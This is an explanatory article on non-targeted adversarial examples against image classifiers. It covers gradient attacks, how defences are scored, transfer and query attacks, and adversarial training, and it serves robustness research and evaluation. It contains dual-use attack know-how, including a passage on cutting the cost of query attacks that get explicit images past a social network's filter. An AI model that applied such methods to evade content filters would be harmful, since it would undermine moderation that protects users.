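# Defences against non-targeted adversarial examples in deep neural networks

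## Non-targeted adversarial examples and how a defence is scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that changes too small for a person to see can make neural networks that recognise images well give wrong answers. An attack is non-targeted if any wrong answer counts as success, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular one. Many papers use "untargeted" instead of "non-targeted".

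Most of the research uses image classifiers, and three labelled image datasets recur in it. MNIST contains small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, including cat, dog, airplane and truck. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, 130 of which are dogs and their relatives.

### Logits, loss and the two goals

To a classifier an image x is a long list of numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them, three colour values for each pixel. The network turns the list into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, written Z(x)₁, Z(x)₂ and so on, and the model's answer is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

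p(i | x) = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

Training also needs a single number for how wrong the model is on a given image. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class y:

L(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

The loss is close to 0 when the model is confident and right, 0.69 when it gives the correct class a probability of one half, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's parameters while the images stay fixed. An attacker does the reverse, holding the parameters fixed and adjusting the image by a perturbation δ:

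- Non-targeted: make L(x + δ, y) as large as possible, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- Targeted: make L(x + δ, t) as small as possible, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where t is the chosen wrong class.

The attacker uses the loss only to search for an adversarial example. A non-targeted attack succeeds when some class other than the true class y has the largest logit, and a targeted attack succeeds when the target class t does.

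The constraint ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how δ is measured. Under the ℓ∞ measure, the size of a perturbation is the largest change to any single number in the image. Under ℓ2, it is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255 as the most common setting for CIFAR-10. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets every value move up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. An attacker can change any number of values, and shifting all 3,072 by the full amount produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, so an ε quoted under one measure cannot be used as an ε under the other. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating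 the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that no distance measure matches human eyesight exactly, and use these because earlier work had settled on them.

### Four ways to find a perturbation

The next four attacks all use gradients, so the attacker must have either the model or a substitute for it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would raise the loss, and how fast the loss would rise.

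**FGSM.** Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step and spends the whole ℓ∞ budget on it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each input value, so every value moves up or down by exactly ε. A targeted attack changes the plus to a minus and replaces y with t.

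For example, suppose a toy classifier has three inputs and three classes, and each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs. The image is x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.5), and its correct class is cat. With ε = 0.1, the step is calculated as follows.

| Class | Weights | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (4, 0, 1) | 2.9 | 0.58 | 2.4 | 0.42 |
| dog | (2, 4, 0) | 2.4 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 0.52 |
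| truck | (0, −1, 2) | 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.4 | 0.06 |

For a linear model, the gradient of the loss is a sum over the wrong classes. Each term is the class's probability times the difference between its weights and those of the true class. Here the sum is 0.35 × (−2, 4, −1) plus 0.06 × (−4, −1, 1), or roughly (−0.9, 1.3, −0.3). The signs are minus, plus, minus, so the attacked image is (0.5, 0.4, 0.4). The loss on cat rises from 0.54 to 0.86, and the model's answer changes to dog.

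The change of 0.1 in this example is large. A much smaller change is enough for real images because they have many more inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that if the weights of a linear score have average magnitude m, a sign-aligned step of size ε on n inputs moves the score by ε·m·n. With ε = 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, the score moves by about 96 times m, although each value moves by only about 3% of its range. They tested FGSM on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, for which FGSM provably gives the worst perturbation within the budget. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

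**PGD.** A deep network is only roughly linear, and the gradient at the starting image can be a poor guide a full step away. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient at each one. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the general name for this procedure:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

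Here α is the small step size, and Π clips each pixel value to within ε of its value in the original image. Kurakin and colleagues also kept values inside the valid pixel range. They used steps of one pixel level, and their rule for the number of steps gives ten when ε is 8 levels.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, repeatedly started the search from random points inside the budget, including 100,000 times for each of five example images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses for any one image were close together, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss will not do much better than PGD. The evidence is experimental, and they concede that isolated perturbations with much higher loss could exist without gradient search finding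 them.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, whereas FGSM and PGD try to increase the loss as much as possible within a fixed perturbation budget. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, computes the distance to the boundary with each wrong class, steps to the closest boundary, and repeats until the label changes. Finally, it enlarges the perturbation by 2% so that the image crosses the boundary.

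DeepFool needs only one step in the toy classifier. The distance to a boundary is the gap between two logits divided by the ℓ2 length of the difference in their weights. This is 0.5/√21, about 0.11, for dog and 2.2/√18, about 0.52, for truck. DeepFool therefore moves the input to the dog boundary with a perturbation of about (−0.05, 0.10, −0.02), which is shorter than the FGSM step, which had an ℓ2 length of 0.17. On real networks DeepFool is greedy and does not guarantee the smallest perturbation.

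**Carlini-Wagner.** Carlini and Wagner also minimise distance, but hand the problem to a general-purpose optimiser and let it run for thousands of steps. In the ℓ2 version the attacker minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The inner difference is the strongest other class's lead over the target t, and it becomes negative once t is ahead. The constant c sets the weight given to the label relative to the distance, and the attack searches for the smallest c that still works. To make the attack non-targeted, one can either target each wrong class and keep the result closest to the original input, or use the true class's lead over the strongest other class in f.

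The setting κ, called the confidence, determines how far ahead the wrong class must be before a larger lead stops improving the attack's objective. At κ = 0, the image ends just across the boundary. At κ = 1 in the toy example, dog's logit must exceed cat's by 1, and the shortest perturbation that achieves this is about 0.33 long, three times the distance to the boundary. Examples with this extra distortion more often fool other models too. Carlini and Wagner found that the transfer success rate between two ordinary MNIST networks rose steadily as κ increased from 0 to 20, where it was close to 100%.

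Carlini and Wagner's attack also showed that a weak search can make a network seem more robust than it is. On the same ImageNet classifier, the average ℓ2 perturbation for a non-targeted success was 0.91 with DeepFool and 0.32 with their attack, so relying on DeepFool would have made the classifier seem nearly three times as robust as it was.

### Where a non-targeted search ends up

A non-targeted attacker accepts any wrong class, but the class that results is far from random. In the toy classifier, dog contributes to the gradient with a weight of 0.35 and truck with 0.06, so the step goes mostly towards dog. A targeted FGSM step towards truck with the same ε of 0.1 gives the image (0.5, 0.2, 0.6), which the model still labels cat. Changing the label to truck takes an ε of more than 0.38, while changing it to dog takes little more than 0.07. The search moves towards the class that is easiest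 to reach, which for natural images is often one that looks similar to the original class.

Hou, Han and Li (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, make the same argument for deep networks, whose last layer is linear. Each wrong class contributes to the gradient in proportion to the probability that the model already gives it. When they ran non-targeted PGD against an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, it labelled more than 40% of the dog images as cats. An even spread over the nine wrong classes would have been 11% for each.

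The distances that Carlini and Wagner measured on ImageNet fit this account. A randomly chosen target required a distance of 0.96 on average and the least likely class required 2.22, compared with 0.32 for a non-targeted success. Kurakin and colleagues built an attack that targets the least likely class because they found the easy mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another, uninteresting.

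In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) checked the pattern on a larger scale, with 289,244 adversarial images that fooled a model other than the one used to make them. About 71% were classified as one of the model's top five classes for the clean image, and about 85% of the attacked dogs were classified as another kind of dog. The dog figure is high partly because there are so many dog classes. Hoofed mammals, with 17 classes, stayed within their group 44% of the time, which is still far above chance. The attacks targeted a selected class on the first model, so this is indirect evidence about non-targeted search, and the perturbation budget of 38/255 was large.

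If a network mostly misclassifies attacked images of cats as dogs, a defender can use this regularity to know in advance which confusions to prepare for and which would be suspicious. Wang, Li and colleagues (2018) built a defence on this idea in *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-Task Training*. They first compared which classes five attacks pushed CIFAR-10 images into, using 1,000 images per attack. The patterns looked alike as long as the attacks stopped near the decision boundary, but changed with κ = 40 or a much larger FGSM step. A table of likely confusions based on weak attacks therefore does not describe strong ones.

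The most common wrong class does not always resemble the true one. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes a non-targeted attack that passes ImageNet pictures through a small image filter. At one filter strength, 39.1% of the successful adversarial images were classified as "window screen", whereas an even spread would give each class 0.1%. At a stronger setting, the most common class was "swing", with 20.1%, and none of the five most common classes were the same as at the first setting. The wrong classes were still unevenly distributed, but they depended more on the attack than on the picture.

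### Scoring a defence

Wang and colleagues distinguish proactive defences, which try to make the model answer correctly on attacked inputs, from reactive ones, which try to detect attacked inputs so that the system can reject them. These two kinds of defence need different measures of success.

The main measure for a defence that classifies every input is robust accuracy, read alongside clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Salvatore and colleagues define robust accuracy strictly as the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget produces a wrong answer. At a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which gives too many combinations to check, so evaluators run attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since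 a better attack might cause errors on some of those images. Because the estimate depends on the quality of the attacks, the public leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020) uses a standard set called AutoAttack. One standard CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues tested had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

When an evaluator runs several attacks, an image should count as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 clean images correctly, one attack breaks 40 of those, another breaks 45, and 30 images fall to both. Together the attacks break 55 images, so robust accuracy is 35%, compared with 50% and 45% under each attack alone. The choice of test images also affects the score. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on sets of 1,000 adversarial examples that had already succeeded, on which the undefended model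 scored 0%. This is a reasonable way to show improvement, but the percentages are not comparable with robust accuracy over a whole test set.

For a defence that detects and rejects attacked inputs, recall is the share of attacked inputs it flags, precision is the share of flagged inputs that were attacked, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are in the test. On an even mix of 1,000 attacked and 1,000 clean images, the kind of mix Wang and colleagues used, a detector with 70% recall and a 4% false-alarm rate flags 700 attacked images and 40 clean ones, so its precision is 95%. If only 10 inputs in 10,000 are attacks, the same detector flags 7 of them and about 400 clean images, and its precision falls below 2%. Recall and the false-alarm rate do not shift with the mix, so they are more informative about a detector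 in use.

Some defences correct some attacked inputs and reject others. An attack on such a system succeeds only if the model mislabels the input and the detector accepts it, so the evaluator has to count the inputs for which both happen. Adding robust accuracy to the detector's recall from a separate test can count the same image twice. The evaluator also has to report the false-alarm rate, because a system that rejected every input would otherwise look perfect.

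## Deciding what the attacker knows and testing with transferred attacks

A robust accuracy means little unless the evaluator states what the attacker knew. In its original evaluation in 2017, the MagNet defence had a robust accuracy of about 80% when the attacker had to guess one component and 0% when the attacker had that component. A defender therefore has to decide what the attacker knows before running any test.

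### Black-box, grey-box and white-box attackers

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines three levels of attacker knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data, the architecture and any defence. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between. NIST's examples include an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and one who knows the parameters but not the training data.

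Papers on defences define these terms differently. In their work on collaborative multi-task training, Wang and colleagues assume that the grey-box attacker knows the classifier, its parameters and the method of defence, and lacks only the defence's parameters. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, define the grey-box attacker the same way, but their black-box attacker also knows the complete classifier. Vijaykeerthy, Suri and colleagues (2018), in *Hardening Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Cascades*, define an "adaptive black-box" attacker who sees only the model's outputs and trains a copy on them.

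| Attacker | Classifier's parameters | Method of defence | Defence's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, black-box | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, adaptive black-box | hidden, answers visible | hidden | hidden |
| Meng and Chen, black-box | known | not used in the attack | hidden |
| Wang and colleagues, grey-box | known | known | hidden |
| Meng and Chen, grey-box | known | known | hidden |

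Two "black-box" scores can therefore describe quite different attackers, and a reader has to check the definitions before comparing them.

Each level of attacker knowledge supports a different claim. A black-box result shows how often inputs crafted without the model fooled it. It applies only while the model stays secret, because an attacker who has the parameters can run PGD on the model directly. A grey-box result of the kind in the table still applies if the classifier and the method leak, but not if the defence's parameters do. If those parameters leak, the defender can retrain and replace them, whereas a published method stays public. Replacing them helps only if examples crafted against one set of parameters fail against another, so the test has to show that they do.

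A white-box evaluation assumes that the attacker knows everything about the model and its defence, so a leak cannot invalidate the result. The measured accuracy is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues consider white-box attacks nearly impossible to defend against and concentrate on the other two levels of attacker knowledge, which limits what they can claim if an attacker obtains everything. A white-box evaluation should also include transfer attacks, because examples made on another model sometimes succeed when a gradient search fails on a model with useless gradients. These attacks are available to a white-box attacker, who can in principle do whatever a black-box attacker can.

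### MagNet and the attacker's own autoencoders

MagNet relies on the grey-box assumption. It places a detector and a reformer in front of an unchanged classifier. Both are built from autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input. Meng and Chen trained the autoencoders only on ordinary images, so that they would copy ordinary images well and unusual ones badly. The detector rejects an input if the copy differs too much from the original. The reformer passes the copy to the classifier instead of the original, which tends to remove small perturbations.

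Meng and Chen report that MagNet rejected or correctly classified 99.5% of Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 examples on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10 when the examples were crafted on the classifier alone. When they ran the attack through the reformer, accuracy fell to 0%. They concluded that a white-box defence was not feasible and relied instead on keeping the autoencoder secret, which they compared to keeping a cryptographic key. For CIFAR-10, they trained eight autoencoders with a penalty for resembling one another, and the system picked one at random as its reformer.

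Examples crafted on one of the eight autoencoders failed more than 90% of the time when the system used a different one, and almost always succeeded when it used the same one. When the system picked an autoencoder at random, its accuracy was between 80% and 82%. If accuracy is 92.5% when the attacker has the wrong autoencoder, which happens seven times in eight, the expected overall accuracy is about 81%. The experiment tested an attacker who prepares for a single autoencoder and hopes the system picks it.

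A grey-box attacker can prepare for many at once. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the 16 that the defender would use. They then looked for one small perturbation that worked against all 32, by minimising

‖δ‖₂² + c · Σⱼ max( max{Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ , −κ ) + d · Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ , 0 )

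Here x′ = x + δ is the attacked image, Rⱼ(x′) is reformer j's copy of it, Dⱼ(x′) is detector j's score, and τⱼ is that detector's rejection threshold. The first sum pushes the target class ahead under every reformer. The second is zero once every detector accepts the image. Carlini and Wagner set their own detectors to reject 1% of clean images, ten times the defender's rate of 0.1%, and set κ to 1, to give the examples some margin against unfamiliar autoencoders.

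The attack reached its chosen class 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. The mean ℓ2 perturbation was larger than on the unprotected classifier, rising from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner did not need the defender's parameters, because perturbations that fooled 32 autoencoders they had trained themselves also fooled the defender's. The comparison with cryptography fails here, since generating your own key does not let you decrypt messages protected by someone else's. Meng and Chen had tested only non-targeted attacks because these are harder to defend against. Carlini and Wagner used targeted attacks, but every successful targeted attack is also a successful non-targeted one.

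*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that MagNet fails even against an attacker who is unaware of any defence, if the attack measures perturbations by the sum of the absolute changes. MagNet still stopped the original Carlini-Wagner attack in that setting, so its high black-box scores had depended on which attacks its designers tried.

### Running a transfer test

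In a transfer test, the evaluator crafts adversarial examples on a substitute model and then gives them to the defended model. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of such attacks, calls the substitute the "surrogate" and the defended model the "victim". Other papers call the defended model the "target", which is unrelated to the target class of a targeted attack.

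The choice of substitute models affects the result more than any other step. An undefended model trained on the same data is the usual minimum. Wang and colleagues give the attacker the defender's exact training set, which makes the test stricter. Vijaykeerthy and colleagues instead gather separate images, label them with the defended model's answers and train the substitute on those. For CIFAR-10, they used images from STL-10 and took frogs from ImageNet because STL-10 has none. After breaking MagNet, Carlini and Wagner advised anyone who claims grey-box security to use a copy of the defence as the substitute. If the defender trained on adversarial examples from other models, as in ensemble adversarial training, the test also needs substitutes that were not used in that training.

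*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows how much the results depend on the choice of substitute network. Wang, Zheng and colleagues, a different group from the one behind collaborative multi-task training, crafted non-targeted examples with plain PGD at ε = 16/255. Examples from a standard ResNet-50, a common image network, fooled three other standard ImageNet classifiers 6.2% of the time on average. Examples from Swin-B, an adversarially trained network, fooled four standard classifiers 78.5% of the time. An evaluator who used only the ResNet-50 would have reported that about 94% of the examples failed to fool the classifiers, but only about 21% failed when the same attack used Swin-B.

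Next, the evaluator crafts examples with several attacks at a stated budget and confirms that they work on the substitute. In a targeted test by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, the AWT attack reached the chosen class on only 13.6% of images on the substitute, so its transfer rate of 0.0% is weak evidence about the other models. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the evaluator should also raise the confidence κ, which helps examples transfer.

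Tests with transferred attacks need a control for the size of the perturbation. OPS, a 2025 attack that transforms the input during the search to improve transfer, fooled other standard classifiers 71.9% of the time with a budget of 16/255 and 14.3% with 4/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that success at the larger budget may come from general damage to the picture, and they prefer the smaller one for non-targeted tests. But a smaller budget would lower the success rate whatever the cause, so the drop does not show that general damage explains the success at 16/255. Random noise of the same size is a more direct control. If it fools the defended model about as often as the attack does, the attack's success can be explained by the size of the perturbation alone.

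The evaluator then runs the unaltered examples through the complete defended system, including any detector, and counts the failures. Images that the system already got wrong should not count as successes for the attacker. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) therefore computes the success rate only over images that the attacked detector classified correctly before the attack. Robust accuracy can be calculated from this rate and the clean accuracy. If the clean accuracy is 90% and the success rate is 20%, the model still classifies 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% of all test images correctly under that attack. Wang, Zheng and colleagues set out to use only images that every system in the comparison classifies correctly. This tests all the systems on the same images, but it favours easy images, so robust accuracy can no longer be calculated this way.

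The report should give the result for every pair of substitute and defended model, together with the budget, the attack settings and the clean accuracy. It should also give the worst case over all substitutes, because an average can hide the one that works and a real attacker can try them all. As with several attacks, an image counts as a failure if the example from any substitute fools the defended model. For targeted examples, the report should give both the rate of reaching the chosen class and the rate of causing any error.

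### Why targeted examples transfer less often

Those two rates can differ widely. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured both on five ImageNet networks, using 100 images that all five classified correctly. For each image, they chose a target class very different in meaning from the true class. Non-targeted examples made for one network fooled another between 61% and 95% of the time. Targeted examples produced the chosen label on another network between 0% and 4% of the time.

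Liu and colleagues then crafted each example on four networks together and tested it on the fifth. The fifth network now gave targeted examples the chosen label in 11% to 46% of cases, while non-targeted examples fooled it at least 94% of the time. They also sent examples to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they did not know. Of the targeted examples from the four-network attack, 76% received labels unrelated to the true content, but only 18% received labels close to the target. The researchers judged these matches by eye. The 76% figure is the relevant one for a non-targeted defence, because a targeted attack that misses its chosen label may still cause an error.

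Part of the explanation is geometric. Liu and colleagues examined a flat slice through the space of images around one image, along one network's gradient and a random direction. The region in which each network gave the correct label had nearly the same outline for all five networks, so a perturbation that moved the image out of that region for one network usually did so for the others. But no network produced more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels within the slice, so most target classes did not appear there. In a second slice, drawn towards a target class using four networks, the fifth network also had a region with the target label, but a much smaller one.

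These perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 pixel levels for a single substitute and about 30 for the targeted four-network attack. A perturbation within a budget of 16/255 cannot exceed 16 levels on that measure. Examples with perturbations smaller than 2 levels fooled the network they were made on but transferred poorly. The newer figures from Wang, Zheng and colleagues come from attacks with smaller budgets and a single standard ResNet-50 as the substitute.

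| Test | Any error | Chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, one substitute | 61–95% | 0–4% |
| Liu and colleagues, four substitutes | 94–100% | 11–46% |
| Wang, Zheng and colleagues, PGD, 16/255 | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| Wang, Zheng and colleagues, OPS, 16/255 | 71.9% | 11.7% |
| Wang, Zheng and colleagues, OPS, 4/255 | 14.3% | 0.3% |

The two columns come from separate runs, one non-targeted and one targeted. OPS has narrowed the gap, but it did much better than the other attacks. The next best of the seven reached the chosen class 1.6% of the time at 16/255. The comparison probably understates what a determined attacker could do, since each search ran for only ten steps and it left out attacks on several substitutes at once, which had worked for Liu and colleagues.

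The choice of target may also affect whether a targeted attack transfers. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes targeted transfer attacks on 12 models that take both images and text. On all 12, successful attacks started from images slightly more similar to the target image than failed attacks did. The comparison grouped attacks by outcome afterwards, so it cannot show that similarity caused the success. It does fit the general pattern that nearby classes are easier to reach, and it suggests that the distant targets chosen by Liu and colleagues made their test hard.

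### Transfer between defended models

Most studies of transfer use standard models as targets. Wang, Zheng and colleagues asked whether models with similar defences share weaknesses, so that an attacker who breaks a public one also breaks a private one. Their attacker has full access to one substitute model but cannot query the defended system. The main tests used 500 ImageNet-style images and non-targeted attacks at 4/255.

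Their most striking result concerns purifiers, which clean an input before it reaches an ordinary classifier. They attacked eight, ranging from blurring and JPEG compression to diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then remove it step by step. Their substitute was a light diffusion purifier with three denoising steps. They ran PGD through that purifier and the classifier behind it, averaging each gradient over five runs because the purifier's output is partly random. Crafting one example took about 2.3 minutes.

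PGD examples crafted on the classifier alone caused errors behind the eight purifiers 16% of the time on average. Examples crafted through the substitute purifier caused errors 79% of the time on average, with a range from 58.0% to 96.2%. (Wang, Zheng and colleagues report an average of 80.4%, which also counts the classifier with no purifier.) With a budget of 16/255, targeted examples reached the chosen class 81% of the time. If one example gets past all eight purifiers, picking among them at random protects no better than MagNet's random choice of autoencoder did.

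But every one of these systems ended in the same ResNet-50, and the attacker had full access to it. This is MagNet's grey-box setting, in which the classifier is known and the purifier is hidden, so the result does not cover a defender who also hides the classifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reply that a shared classifier does not guarantee transfer. When they used a simple averaging filter as the substitute, the examples fooled DiffPure, one of the diffusion purifiers, only 7.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the diffusion substitute. Whether the attack would work against a different classifier remains untested. The rates also include some ordinary mistakes, since accuracy on clean inputs averaged about 93% after purification.

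The evidence from adversarially trained classifiers is cleaner, because those systems had no component in common, and the effect is much smaller. Among four such classifiers, PGD examples from one fooled another 5.8% of the time on average at 4/255, while direct attacks on each classifier succeeded on 14% to 42% of images. Examples from a standard ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, so sharing an architecture helped transfer very little. To look for a cause, Wang, Zheng and colleagues mapped which pixel values each model was sensitive to, and in which direction. The maps overlapped among adversarially trained models but hardly at all among standard ones. A private adversarially trained model is thus somewhat exposed to attacks built on public ones, and the exposure grows with the perturbation budget, with the average transfer rate reaching 37.2% at 16/255.

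### Attacks that query the model

An attacker who can query the target model does not need a good substitute model. NIST divides query attacks into score-based attacks, where the attacker sees probabilities or logits, and decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the final label.

An attacker who can see the model's scores can estimate the gradient instead of calculating it. In the toy classifier of the previous section, adding 0.01 to the second input raises the loss on cat from 0.541 to 0.554. Dividing the unrounded rise by 0.01 gives a slope of 1.37, close to the exact value of 1.35. Repeating this for each input gives an estimate of the whole gradient. For a CIFAR-10 image, one gradient would take 3,073 queries, one for the original image and one for each of its 3,072 values. Practical methods use fewer queries by probing random directions or searching in other ways.

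With labels alone, the attacker usually starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and works back towards the original. A binary search along the line between the two finds a point x_b on the decision boundary. The attacker then submits n slightly shifted copies of that point and combines the answers:

estimated direction = (1/n) Σᵢ φ(x_b + h·uᵢ) · uᵢ

Each uᵢ is a random direction, h is a small distance, and φ is +1 if the model's label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The sum adds the directions that lead to errors and subtracts the others, so the average points roughly towards the wrong side of the boundary. The attacker uses this direction to find a boundary point closer to the original image and repeats the process.

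The first attack of this kind, the Boundary Attack, needed more than 100,000 queries per ImageNet picture, according to Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*. They say later attacks have reduced this by one to three orders of magnitude, which means roughly 100 to 10,000 queries. According to NIST, recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000. An evaluator should report the query count with every result, because a search that stops early leaves a larger perturbation and makes the model look more robust.

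Queries can also get the attacker's accounts banned. Salmani and colleagues consider someone trying to get explicit images past a social network's filter. The filter flags about half of the queries in a standard decision-based attack, so if the network bans an account after ten violations, the attacker loses one about every 20 posts. Earlier "stealthy" attacks avoided flagged queries but made about a million unflagged ones for every 100 flagged. At a limit of 2,400 posts per day, a million posts would use up the daily allowance of about 400 accounts. Salmani and colleagues instead minimise the total cost of flagged and unflagged queries, for example by replacing the binary search with one that takes smaller steps towards the flagged side. In some settings, this approach cuts the cost by up to 40%.

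A defender can make query attacks harder by hiding scores, limiting the number of queries and banning accounts. None of these measures affects a transfer attack, because the first input the system receives may already be the finished adversarial example.

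## Building the baseline with adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. It is the usual baseline because it has withstood attacks that broke most other defences. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) builds on one version of it because that version was the only defence that a well-known review of defences against white-box attackers had failed to break. Anyone who proposes an extra output or extra classes should first train this baseline on the same network and data, then show what the addition contributes.

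### The min-max objective and the training loop

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on clean images. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each image with the largest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and E for the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the non-targeted attack described earlier, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the results of that attack. If the inner maximum were small for every image, no perturbation within the budget could change an answer. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so in practice the trainer uses PGD to approximate it:

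1. Take a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
3. Run K steps of PGD against the current network, keeping its parameters fixed.
4. Compute the loss of the attacked images on their correct labels and update the parameters once, treating the perturbations as constants.
5. Take the next batch and attack it from scratch, because the network has changed.

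Step 4 needs justification because changing the parameters also changes the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, which shows that for smooth functions the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, since real networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. As practical evidence, they report that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

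The toy classifier from the first section shows one pass through the loop. FGSM with ε = 0.1 moved the cat image to (0.5, 0.4, 0.4), where the model gave cat a probability of 0.42 and dog 0.52. For a linear model, the update adds a multiple of the attacked image to the weights of the correct class and subtracts multiples from the others. With a learning rate of 1, the cat weights gain 0.58 times the attacked image, while the dog weights lose 0.52 times and the truck weights 0.06 times. The logits for the attacked image become 2.73 for cat and 2.30 for dog, and the loss falls from 0.86 to 0.56. After this update, no perturbation of size 0.1 changes the model's answer on the cat image. A real network has to resist such perturbations on tens of thousands of images at once, and each update can undo some of the progress made on earlier ones.

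### One-step or many-step attacks

The compute needed for adversarial training depends mainly on the number of attack steps. Each PGD step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, so training with K steps takes about K + 1 times as much compute as ordinary training. FGSM is appealing because it needs only one step.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet classifier on FGSM examples and found that it was more accurate on FGSM images with ε = 16/255 (87.0%) than on clean images (76.6%). This effect, which they called label leaking, occurs because FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and a single step produces such a regular pattern that the network can learn to infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with one-step attacks aimed at the class to which the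 network gave the lowest probability, with accuracy of 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% on attacked ones.

Removing the leak left the network vulnerable to iterative attacks. Against an iterative attack aimed at the least likely class, a network trained on one-step examples had an accuracy of 1.5% at ε = 16/255, compared with 0.7% for an undefended one. Against the iterative non-targeted attack, its accuracy was 23.2%, slightly below the undefended network's 25.9%. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* attributes most of the apparent robustness from one-step training to gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradient is no longer useful to the attacker.

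*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports that label leaking occurs even when the attack does not use the correct label, although Kurakin and colleagues thought that avoiding the label would prevent it. On networks trained with one-step examples, a small step in the direction meant to increase the loss could even lower it. With any training attack, higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones is a sign that the attack has failed.

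One-step training can also appear to work for many epochs (passes through the training data) and then collapse. Wong, Rice and Kolter called this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). Within about an epoch, accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero, while accuracy under the one-step training attack stays high or rises. Wong and colleagues found that one-step training could work quite well if each attack started from a random point and the step was not too large. They also tested the model periodically with PGD and stopped training when the test showed the collapse.

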